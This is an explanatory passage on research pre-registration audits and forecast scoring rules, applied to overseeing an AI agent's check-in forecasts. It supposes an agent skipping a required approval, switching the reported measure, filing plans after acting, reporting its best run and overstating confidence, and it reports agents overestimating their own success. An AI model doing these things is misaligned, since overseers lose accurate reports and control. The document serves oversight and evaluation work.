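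The main purpose of filing plans in advance is to stop researchers from choosing what to report after seeing the data. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher tests its effect on 20 unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the researcher reports only that outcome, readers will think the risk of a false alarm was 5%.

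This kind of search is called p-hacking. It can also involve trying several analyses, leaving out inconvenient participants, or stopping the study as soon as the result becomes significant. Researchers may instead notice a pattern in the data and write the article as if they had predicted it. Neither practice requires dishonesty, since someone who sees the data first can easily come to believe that the analysis with the best result was always the sensible one.

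Psychologists took up pre-registration after discovering how unreliable their published findings were. In 2015, a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36 of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large on average.

### How often researchers kept to their plans

Several teams have compared plans with published articles. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article that earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. *Preregistration specificity and adherence* (Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues, 2024) looked at research on gambling. *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)* (Clayson, Carbine and colleagues) covered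 studies that record the brain's electrical activity. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) pooled earlier audits, nearly all about medicine.

| Field | Sample | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 27 studies | 2 had no deviations, 1 disclosed all of its deviations, and 24 had at least one that they did not fully disclose |
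| Gambling | 20 articles | 13 had undeclared deviations |
| Brain activity | 92 papers | 15 followed their plans completely |
| Mostly medicine | 6,314 studies | An estimated 29–37% differed from the plan in a primary outcome |

The medical studies look much better than the psychology studies, partly because the auditors counted different things. Claesen and colleagues counted any departure from the planned hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusion rules, procedure or analysis. One team planned to test 80 children and recruited 81 by mistake, which counted as a deviation even though the team disclosed it. The medical figure covers only the primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure.

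Changes to a primary outcome can be serious. The TARG group gives the example of a trial of a brain procedure for tremor. Researchers registered it with complications as the primary outcome and effectiveness as a secondary one, but the article presented the improvement in patients' hand tremor as the primary outcome. An agent would be doing something similar if it committed to avoiding outages and then reported how much money it had saved.

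Disclosure was poor in medicine too. The TARG group estimated that only 4–19% of studies with a discrepancy in any outcome disclosed one. Results varied widely between audits. The group calculated that another similar audit could find a changed primary outcome in 10% to 68% of studies.

Many of these departures were probably innocent. When Claesen and colleagues asked the researchers about them, some said that a journal's reviewers had suggested the change, or that the plan contained a typo. Others had thought a detail too trivial to mention, such as removing two responses sent from the same internet address. Clayson told The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, a neuroscience newsletter, that the low adherence in brain research did not imply fraud, and that busy researchers probably gave little priority to reporting small changes.

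The medical data are harder to interpret. The TARG group estimated that 49–66% of outcome discrepancies favoured a statistically significant result, which could mean an even split or a moderate tilt towards significance. Studies with a discrepancy were no more likely to report significant results than studies without one, but only seven audits had data on this. These figures do not suggest that most researchers switched outcomes to get a better result, though some may well have.

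Still, a reader who saw the badge but didn't open the plan would have been misled about most of the psychology studies. Nine of the 25 studies with deviations disclosed none of them. The most common undisclosed changes were to the analysis (13 studies) and to the rules for excluding participants (12 studies). Both are easy ways to alter a result after seeing the data.

### Why vague plans look better than they are

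The psychology audit started with 38 plans, but Claesen and colleagues could check only 27. For four of the others, they could not tell which document was the final plan, and seven lacked basic information such as the sample size or the analysis. Among the 27, they recorded no deviation if a plan was loose enough that the article might have followed it. They acknowledge that this rule was unfair to researchers who had written precise plans.

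Heirene and colleagues had the same problem with the gambling studies. For 18 of the 20 articles, they could not tell whether researchers had treated outliers (extreme values that can distort an average) as planned. They also scored 53 gambling plans for specificity on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 0.97. Much higher scores are possible. One plan scored 2.64, but two of the auditors had written it to do well on the same criteria, before they thought of doing the audit.

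One remedy is to combine specificity and adherence in a single score, as van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues do in *A preregistration of the project 'The effectiveness of preregistration'*. They divide a study into five parts: its two main variables, the data collection, the statistical model and the rule for drawing a conclusion. Each part of the plan gets 2 points if fully specific, 1 if partly specific and 0 if vague. They multiply these points by 1 if the researchers followed that part of the plan and by 0 if they did not, then add the five results for a maximum score of 10.

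The same method works for the cloud-bill agent from the earlier sections, whose plan also had five parts. "List the jobs", "get the database team's approval", "move the rest" and "switch off the old servers" are arguably specific enough for 2 points each. "Move a test batch" might get 1, because the agent didn't name the jobs in the batch. The agent did everything except get the approval, so it scores 2 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 7. If the third step had been "consult colleagues as needed", the score would still be 7, because a vague step earns nothing even if the agent doesn't contradict it. A reviewer who only counted contradictions would have rated the vaguer plan higher, because it had none and the original had one.

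It is not clear that researchers are getting better at writing specific plans and keeping to them. Heirene and colleagues found that plans for gambling studies became more specific between 2017 and 2019, with a slight drop in 2020. But *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, from van den Akker's project, reports no change over time in either specificity or consistency. Researchers were best at specifying and keeping to their definitions of variables. Most inconsistencies concerned data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules.

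### Did filing a plan change the results?

If pre-registration stops researchers from picking their best-looking results, registered studies should report fewer successes. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this pattern in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and all the later ones had.

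Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 onwards. Yet 12 of the later trials showed a significant improvement in some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, they might have reported success in about half of the later trials, which is close to the earlier rate.

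Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the fall. Harder comparisons do not explain it, since 64% of the later trials tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. A loss of industry support does not explain it either, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the NHLBI had become more involved in designing the trials. Because so much changed at about the same time, Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall.

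In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) had more data and could compare studies from the same years. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They also separated basic registrations from pre-analysis plans, which people often confuse. A basic registration may record little more than that a trial will take place, while a pre-analysis plan lists the hypotheses the researchers will test and how they will test them.

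Economists often divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and call the effect significant if the ratio is above 1.96 (or below −1.96). If researchers p-hack, adjusting their analyses until an effect counts as significant, too many results will fall just above 1.96 and too few just below. Brodeur and colleagues' main method was therefore to calculate what share of the results close to the threshold were significant.

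Registration alone made almost no difference. The share that passed was about 2 percentage points lower in registered trials than in unregistered ones, which could easily be chance. But among registered trials, the share was about 10 points lower for those with a pre-analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that significant results were 2.09 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones in registered trials without a plan, and 1.38 times as likely in those with one.

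Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as pre-registered if the researchers registered it before it ended, so some may have seen data before registering. Only 29 articles reported trials registered before they started. Researchers also chose whether to write a plan, and those who did may have been more careful in general. The 10-point difference depends partly on statistical adjustments for the journal and the kind of authors. Without them, the difference was about 6 points and could have been due to chance.

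Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* compares 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not pre-registered. The registered studies did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects, but they more often included a calculation of how many participants they needed. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research linking brain measurements to psychological traits, found the expected lower rate of positive results among pre-registered studies, with 21 of 26 (81%) reporting a significant effect, compared with 475 of 489 others (97%). With only 26 registered studies, this is weak evidence.

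Filing a plan, then, probably does little by itself. The economics results suggest that a plan helps when it is detailed enough to rule something out. So a principal who asks an agent for a statement at each check-in and accepts whatever it sends may get little benefit.

### Can a registered plan still be a bad plan?

Critics of pre-registration point out that a researcher can file a poor plan and follow it faithfully. Heirene and colleagues summarise the objections of Pham and Oh, who argued in 2021 that pre-registration takes a lot of time, discourages exploration and can commit researchers to a flawed design. Claesen and colleagues agree that strictly following a methodologically flawed plan would be bad judgement. In 2020, Rubin asked whether researchers could get some of the benefits just as well by publishing an open account of what they did.

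The best reply comes from the psychologist Daniël Lakens, who argued in 2019 that pre-registration lets other people judge the severity of a test, meaning how capable it was of proving a prediction wrong. Heirene and colleagues illustrate severity with a researcher who predicts that problem gamblers will differ from other gamblers on some trait in a personality questionnaire. This prediction can hardly fail, because two groups will almost never score exactly the same on every trait. If the researcher instead predicts that they will differ only in extraversion, by two to four points, the prediction could easily fail, so a success is more impressive.

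Without a dated plan, readers can't know whether the researcher predicted the difference in extraversion or found it by looking through all the traits. Lakens's argument holds even if the plan is poor, because readers can see the flaws in the design and judge the result accordingly. His argument is also a partial answer to Rubin. Open reporting would give readers the same information if researchers always did it, but the audits found that they often didn't. The auditors could discover this only because the researchers had filed plans.

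An agent's forecasts also differ in severity. The cloud agent's forecast that the bill would fall by at least 8% was a more severe test than a forecast that it would "go down".

### What carries over to agents

In 29 of the 89 articles that the TARG group reviewed, the auditors found studies that researchers had registered only after the work had begun or even finished. An agent could do the same by moving half of the jobs first and then forecasting that the move would succeed. The principal should therefore keep the statement where the agent cannot edit it, and check the log to see what the agent had already done when it filed. If the agent amends the statement, the principal should keep both versions, as a later section discusses.

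Agents can also try things many times at little cost. Vaccaro describes the problem this creates in research that uses AI agents in place of human participants. Researchers can reword and rerun such an experiment in seconds for pennies, and readers may never learn about the discarded versions. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the opposite effect.

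Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering. A principal could ask a working agent for a similar disclosure. If an agent runs a speed test 30 times and reports the fastest run, its figure may be accurate but mislead readers about normal performance. In its advance statement, the agent should specify which run it will report or commit to reporting the average of all of them.

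The record of pre-registration also shows that somebody has to compare the plan with the finished study. *Psychological Science* awarded its badges without reviewing the plans. The American Economic Association's journals have required field experiments to be registered since January 2018, but Brodeur and colleagues found that only 35% of the test results in those journals came from trials registered before they ended. Sending the plan to a reviewer may not be enough either. The TARG group describes an experiment in which medical journals' reviewers received information about each study's registration, with no detectable effect on discrepancies between the registrations and the published papers. At an AI agent's check-in, a specific person or program should be responsible for checking the agent's statement item by item.

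### Where agents differ from studies

A scientist's job is to measure a result, while an agent's job is usually to bring one about. Researchers who change their analysis halfway through to get a positive finding mislead their readers. But if the cloud agent notices in the second week that the savings are too small and finds another unused server to switch off, the firm saves more money. The principal would probably welcome this, as long as the agent had permission. So a departure from an agent's plan is not suspicious merely because it improved the result.

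Choosing the measure afterwards is still misleading, whether a scientist or an agent does it. Because an agent can influence the outcome, it can also make its own forecasts come true, a problem that honest scientists rarely have. A later section covers how scoring might encourage this.

Agents are easier to audit than researchers in one respect, because software can record an agent's actions as they happen. Claesen and colleagues had to compare each plan with the published article, which is the researchers' own account of what they did. They changed 14 of their 162 assessments after showing them to the researchers, and they note that access to the raw data and analysis code might have changed some of their findings. A principal with a log of an agent's actions can find an undisclosed deviation at the next check-in instead of years later. Matching a log to a loosely written plan is still difficult,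 as the previous section showed.

An agent can also write a plan in minutes. Brodeur and colleagues point out that a thorough pre-analysis plan can take economists a long time, which especially burdens those with few assistants. The principal can therefore reasonably ask an agent for more detail than a journal asks of a scientist. But someone still has to read the plan, because a 40-page plan that nobody checks is no better than an unread registration.

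Finally, an agent files far more often than a research team, which normally files one plan per study. Many of those plans also have no published result to compare them with. Of the 385 brain-activity studies that Clayson and colleagues found, only 92 had led to papers by the time of the audit. An agent with a check-in every two weeks files 26 statements a year. If each contains four forecasts, the principal will have 104 results to check them against and can see whether the agent regularly skips approvals or overestimates savings. Registered hypotheses usually give only the direction of an effect, or sometimes its size, but an agent attaches probabilities to its forecasts, so the principal can check those against the results too.

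## How is a forecast scored, and how many are needed?

The simplest way to grade an agent's forecasts is to count hits. The agent scores a hit if it gave an event a probability above 50% and the event happened, or below 50% and it didn't. The cloud agent made three yes-or-no forecasts for its first two weeks, about the bill, outages and the 40 jobs, and got two hits.

Counting correct forecasts ignores how confident the agent was. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds describe a forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't. Every forecast counts as correct, but anyone who took the probabilities at face value would treat each event as close to a coin toss.

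Counting hits also gives an agent no reason to state what it believes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about studies that grade language models this way. If the cloud agent thinks the bill has a 60% chance of falling far enough, it can expect the same number of hits whether it states 60%, 80% or 99%. A principal who reads "99%" then learns only that the agent thinks success is more likely than failure.

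### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a forecast of 100% for something that doesn't happen scores 1.

The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better. The cloud agent gave the bill a 70% chance of falling by at least 8%. The bill did not fall that much, an outcome to which the agent had given a 30% chance, so its score is −ln(0.30), or 1.20.

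| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill falls by at least 8% | 70% | No | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| No outage lasts over ten minutes | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| All 40 jobs are on the new servers | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Mean | | | 0.18 | 0.49 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Suppose the agent believes that an event has a 60% chance but states 80% to impress its principal. It expects a Brier score of 0.04 six times in ten and 0.64 four times in ten:

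0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28

If it states 60%, it expects less:

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

Whatever probability an agent believes, it gets its best expected Brier score by stating that probability. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) prove this in *Foresight Arena*, a paper on a benchmark for AI forecasters. If the true probability is q and the agent states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The agent can't change the second term, which depends only on the event. The first term is zero only if p equals q. Overstating or understating the probability by 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the expected score.

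Squaring the difference is essential because, with the plain difference, an agent could improve its expected score by overstating its confidence. An agent that believes an outcome is 60% likely would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.40 for saying 100%.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on very confident forecasts. If a long outage had occurred, the cloud agent's 95% forecast that there would be none would have got a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic score of 3.0. A 99.9% forecast would have got 1.00 and 6.9. Its Brier score is hardly worse, even though it put the chance of an outage fifty times lower. The logarithmic score is therefore more informative about rare disasters, but a single forecast of 100% that fails gets an infinite penalty, and the average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

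A principal could cap the logarithmic score's penalty by treating any probability below a floor, such as 0.1%, as equal to that floor. But as *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) notes, the capped score is no longer proper. An agent that is 99.95% sure would then expect a better score by claiming 100%. The Brier score is probably safer for regular check-ins, with the logarithmic score reported beside it when forecasts concern rare and serious events. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both, along with calibration.

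The proof above assumes that the true probability is fixed, whatever the agent does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper in which McCarthy made this assumption explicit, requiring that neither the forecaster nor the person asking could influence the event. A weather forecaster meets that condition, but an agent that forecasts its own work usually doesn't. A later section discusses the possible consequences.

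### Scoring a range

The cloud agent's fourth forecast was an 80% range for its own spending, from $900 to $1,700. Scoring only whether the range contained the actual spending would again reward the wrong thing, since a range from $0 to $1 million would nearly always succeed.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) recommends the interval score, which is the width of the agent's range plus a penalty if the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is 10 times the distance between the result and the range. The multiplier is 2 divided by the chance of falling outside, here 2 ÷ 0.2. The agent spent $1,500, which was inside the range, so its score is the width, 800. If it had spent $1,900, which is $200 outside the range, it would have scored 800 + 10 × 200 = 2,800.

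This formula encourages honesty. Raising the top of the range by a dollar always adds one dollar to the score, but takes ten dollars off if the spending turns out higher. The agent should therefore keep raising the top until the chance of higher spending falls to 10%. By the same reasoning, it should set the bottom where the chance of lower spending is 10%, which leaves an 80% chance that the spending falls within the range.

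Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of producing 95% ranges in a simulation with 100,000 forecasts. The ranges from all three methods contained the result about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges on average still had a worse interval score than a method with slightly wider ranges (10.64 against 9.55), because its ranges shrank to almost nothing when the quantity was hardest to predict.

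An interval score is in the units of the forecast, so a principal can't average a score for spending in dollars with one for delay in hours. Dividing each score by an amount fixed beforehand, such as the agent's budget, makes the scores comparable and keeps the rule proper.

### Calibration and discrimination

An average score doesn't show what kind of mistake an agent makes. An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, its 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to cases that succeed than to cases that fail.

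Suppose three agents each make the same 20 forecasts, and 14 of the events happen.

| Agent | What it states | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 60% for the 14 that happen, 40% for the 6 that don't | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| C | 95% every time | 0.06 | 0 | 0.27 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts can't help the principal decide which job needs a backup plan. Agent B's forecasts separate the successes from the failures perfectly, but they are very underconfident. They are still the most useful of the three agents' forecasts, and the principal could correct for the underconfidence after seeing enough of them.

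The columns come from a formula that Murphy published in 1973 and that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use for AI agents:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty is the overall success rate times the failure rate, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and is the same for all three agents. To get the other two terms, the principal groups forecasts with the same stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a forecast's stated probability and its group's success rate, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between the group's success rate and the overall success rate, averaged in the same way.

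Another common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Agents A and C score 0.5, the same as random guessing, and agent B scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it isn't affected by agent C's overconfidence.

Judging forecasters by calibration alone can favour the less informed. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals choosing a pope from among themselves. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster's 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time, so they are less well calibrated, but the second set of forecasts is more useful. It also gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

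With few forecasts, both terms of the formula are unreliable. If a perfectly calibrated agent makes ten forecasts at 80%, the share that comes true will often be 70% or 90%, and the calculated calibration error will average 0.016 even though the true error is zero. Grouping forecasts into wide bands, such as "60% to 80%", helps a little. When the forecasts are ranges, the principal can count results above and below the range separately. A calibrated agent's spending should exceed the top of its 80% range about one time in ten, so if every miss is above the range, the agent is underestimating its costs.

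### Compared with what?

The cloud agent's mean Brier score of 0.18 beats the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% each time, but that is a low standard. A better comparison is a baseline, a simple forecast of the same events that the principal records at the same check-in. The baseline could be the rate of such events in earlier periods, or the forecasts of a second agent or a person who has read the plan.

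Suppose the firm's records show that half of its earlier cost-cutting projects met their savings target, 90% of two-week periods passed without a long outage, and 60% of server moves finished on time.

| Forecast | Agent | Baseline | Agent's Brier score | Baseline's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 70% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Outage | 95% | 90% | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Jobs | 80% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
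| Mean | | | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The agent did worse than the firm's own averages, but only because of the bill. If the bill had fallen by 8%, the agent's mean would have been 0.04 and the baseline's would still have been 0.14.

Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state, at each step, its confidence that it would complete the task. On recorded runs from three test environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output separated successful runs from failed ones better than the trained agent did in two of the three. Without that comparison, readers might have taken the agent's AUROC of 0.72 in one of those two environments as evidence that it had insight into its own progress.

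Without a baseline, scores from different periods are also hard to compare. An agent that knows the true probability of each event still has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 on events with a 95% chance and 0.24 on events with a 60% chance. Its score could therefore be five times worse in a difficult fortnight than in a routine one, with no change in skill.

Paleka and colleagues show how a mixture of easy and hard questions can distort a ranking. In their example, half the questions are toss-ups and half concern rare events with a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the toss-ups scores about 0.125. A forecaster who has moderate skill on the toss-ups but no insight into the rare events scores about 0.10 and ranks higher.

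ForecastBench, a public benchmark of AI forecasting, has this problem. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the expert human forecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, while newer AI systems answer different ones. The benchmark therefore adjusts its Brier scores for question difficulty. A principal can avoid such adjustments by having the agent and the baseline forecast the same events.

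The principal should then subtract one score from the other rather than divide. Gneiting and Raftery warn that "skill scores", which divide by the baseline's score, are generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper. Suppose the baseline gives a single event an 80% chance. It will score 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so dividing gives the agent's error sixteen times as much weight if the event happens. An agent that believes the chance is 60% would get its best expected ratio by stating 96%. This incentive to exaggerate fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, but it is still strong at a check-in with four forecasts. Subtraction doesn't create the incentive, because the agent's forecast can't change the baseline's score.

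### How many forecasts are enough?

One period of forecasts is very weak evidence of how well an agent is calibrated. The cloud agent's four forecasts, including the spending range, had probabilities of 70%, 95%, 80% and 80%. The expected number of hits was therefore 3.25, and the agent got 3. A perfectly calibrated agent would get 3 or fewer about half the time.

The principal could instead collect forecasts at 80% and decide in advance how few hits would count as evidence of overconfidence. The table shows how often that rule would wrongly flag a calibrated agent, and how often it would correctly flag one whose forecasts come true only 70% or 60% of the time.

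| Forecasts at 80% | Threshold | Calibrated agent accused | 70% agent caught | 60% agent caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 hits or fewer | 3.3% | 15% | 37% |
| 50 | 34 hits or fewer | 3.1% | 43% | 90% |

With ten forecasts, the principal would usually miss even serious overconfidence. With fifty, the principal would catch the 60% agent nine times in ten but would miss the milder case more than half the time. Collecting fifty takes about six months at four forecasts every two weeks.

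Showing that an agent beats a baseline takes even longer, because the two forecasts are often close and the outcome of one event can make either look better. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many forecasts would give an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage, with a 5% risk of a false positive. They assume that events happen about half the time and that the agent's forecasts differ from the baseline's by 15 points.

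| True advantage in Brier score | Forecasts needed | Time at 104 forecasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 6 months |
| 0.02 | 348 | 3 years |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 13 years |

An advantage of 0.02 is larger than it may seem. If the agent knew the true probability every time and the baseline was always 15 percentage points off, the agent's advantage would be 0.15², or 0.0225. A principal with a single agent may never have enough data to confirm small differences in skill. Pooling the records of many copies of an agent that do similar work for different teams would help, if the copies run on the same model.

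### Forecasts that fail together

These figures assume that the forecasts are independent. Forecasts from one period rarely are, because a single event can make several of them wrong. If the cloud provider's network had failed in the second week, it could have caused an outage, delayed the last jobs, raised the agent's spending and kept the old servers running longer.

In the extreme case, ten forecasts at 80% would all succeed or fail together. A calibrated agent would then have a 20% chance of missing all ten, so under the five-hit threshold it would be judged miscalibrated six times as often as the table shows.

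In less extreme cases, the principal can estimate the equivalent number of independent forecasts by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of forecasts per check-in and r is the correlation between the results of two forecasts from the same check-in. With four forecasts per check-in and a correlation of 0.5, a year's 104 forecasts provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. The principal therefore learns more by adding check-ins than by adding forecasts to each one.

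Hathidara had to allow for the same problem when testing agents. All steps of a run share its final result, so treating them as independent makes the conclusions look more certain than they are. For the live tests, Hathidara calculated the margins of error by resampling whole tasks. A principal can likewise resample whole check-ins.

Shared causes also make it risky to run several agents for one period and keep the one with the best score. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting 2025 American politics before the 2024 election. An honest forecaster would allow for either party winning. Another could assume one winner and make every forecast fit, which has about an even chance of producing an excellent score. The best of many forecasters is likely to be one who gambled this way and was lucky. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because under it honesty gives a forecaster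 the best average score but not the best chance of coming first.

### Checking the record as it grows

A principal will look at the agent's record repeatedly, but ordinary statistical tests are designed to be run once, on a number of forecasts fixed in advance. Testing at every check-in and stopping at the first alarming result is a form of p-hacking and raises the risk of a false alarm.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts from each of two equally good forecasters. With one ordinary test after all 600 forecasts, the chance of wrongly concluding that one forecaster was better should be 5%. When Henzi and Ziegel also tested after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped at the first significant result, the error rate rose to 12%.

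Waiting until the end of the year also has a drawback, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster whose predictions err in one direction for six months and in the other for the next six, so the full year looks well calibrated. An agent that underestimated its costs in spring and overestimated them in autumn could pass an annual review in the same way.

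Both papers use e-values, which work like a bet against the agent. The principal starts with an imaginary dollar and stakes all of it on each forecast in turn, at odds that would be fair if the agent's stated probability were right. To test whether events that the agent puts at 80% really happen only 60% of the time, the principal multiplies the money by 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 after each hit and by 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 after each miss. If the agent is calibrated, the bet makes no money on average:

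0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1

A fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The principal can therefore check the total after every forecast, for as long as the agent works, and raise the alarm if it reaches $20. The risk of ever accusing a calibrated agent is at most 5%. If the agent's forecasts come true only 60% of the time, raising the alarm takes about 30 forecasts on average.

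Being able to check the results at any time makes the test less sensitive. An agent with five hits in ten forecasts would fail the one-off test above, but the bet would grow to only 0.75⁵ × 2⁵ = 7.6 dollars. The bet would reach 20 dollars by the tenth forecast only if the agent had four hits or fewer. When Henzi and Ziegel compared rain forecasts for four airports, e-values and ordinary tests led to largely the same conclusions, but they had years of daily data.

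This bet detects only overconfidence. To detect excessive caution too, the principal can run a second bet that the true rate is higher than stated, and average the two totals. The principal must choose all the odds before seeing the results.

When forecasts from the same check-in share a cause, multiplying their results together would count one piece of bad luck several times. The principal can safely average the multipliers within each check-in instead, and then multiply the averages across check-ins. If the principal bets that the cloud agent's true rates are 20 points below its stated ones, the missed forecast about the bill multiplies the money by 1.67, and the three hits multiply it by 0.79, 0.75 and 0.75. The average is 0.99, so after the first two weeks the dollar is worth 99 cents, and the principal has learned almost nothing about the agent's calibration.

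Averaging makes the test very cautious. Even if the agent had missed all four forecasts, the dollar would have grown to only $2.67, and it would take four such check-ins in a row to pass $20. A principal would have good reason to step in after two disastrous periods. The alarm is a standard for concluding that an agent's probabilities are wrong, but the principal can pause the work on much weaker evidence.

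Forecasts that look further ahead than the next check-in overlap, which complicates the calculation again. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) explains a method that Arnold and colleagues developed for overlapping forecasts. If each forecast concerns a date three check-ins away, the principal keeps three separate bets. One covers the first, fourth and seventh forecasts and so on, and the other two cover the forecasts in between. The principal then averages the highest value that each bet has reached, and raises the alarm when this average reaches about 60 dollars instead of 20.

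E-values can also test whether an agent beats its baseline. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* gives a margin of error for the difference in their scores that stays valid however often the principal checks the results.

A running total also shows when an agent's calibration changed. Grob and colleagues tested several statistical models that forecast inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Some of the models were overconfident mainly in particular episodes, such as the global financial crisis and the surge in prices after the pandemic, and tests over the whole period often missed this. An agent's calibration is likely to change on the day its developer replaces the underlying model. The principal should start a new bet that day, because money won or lost against the old model is little evidence about the new one.

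## How well do agents forecast their own success, time and cost?

Researchers have used scores like these to test agents' forecasts of their own work, mostly on programming tasks that a computer can grade. They found that agents expect to succeed far more often than they do. Agents also tend to overestimate how long a task will take and underestimate how much computing it will use.

### Will the work succeed?

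Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 demanding software repairs, which changed 107 lines in four files on average. A second copy of each model made estimates before, during and after the repairs. For the estimates made afterwards, it could read the finished repair and explore the altered program, but it could not see the test results.

| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
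|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful repairs put it below 30%. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard repairs.

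All three models were better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, although they knew less. This finding is tentative, because with 100 tasks the margins of error are wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT's score before the work) and none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair draws attention away from how hard the task was. For example, before work began on adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of an option would be hard to find without outside documentation. After reading the finished code, it gave 82%, but the repair failed.

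Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, the average estimated chance of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. A principal who stopped the work whenever the estimate fell would have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

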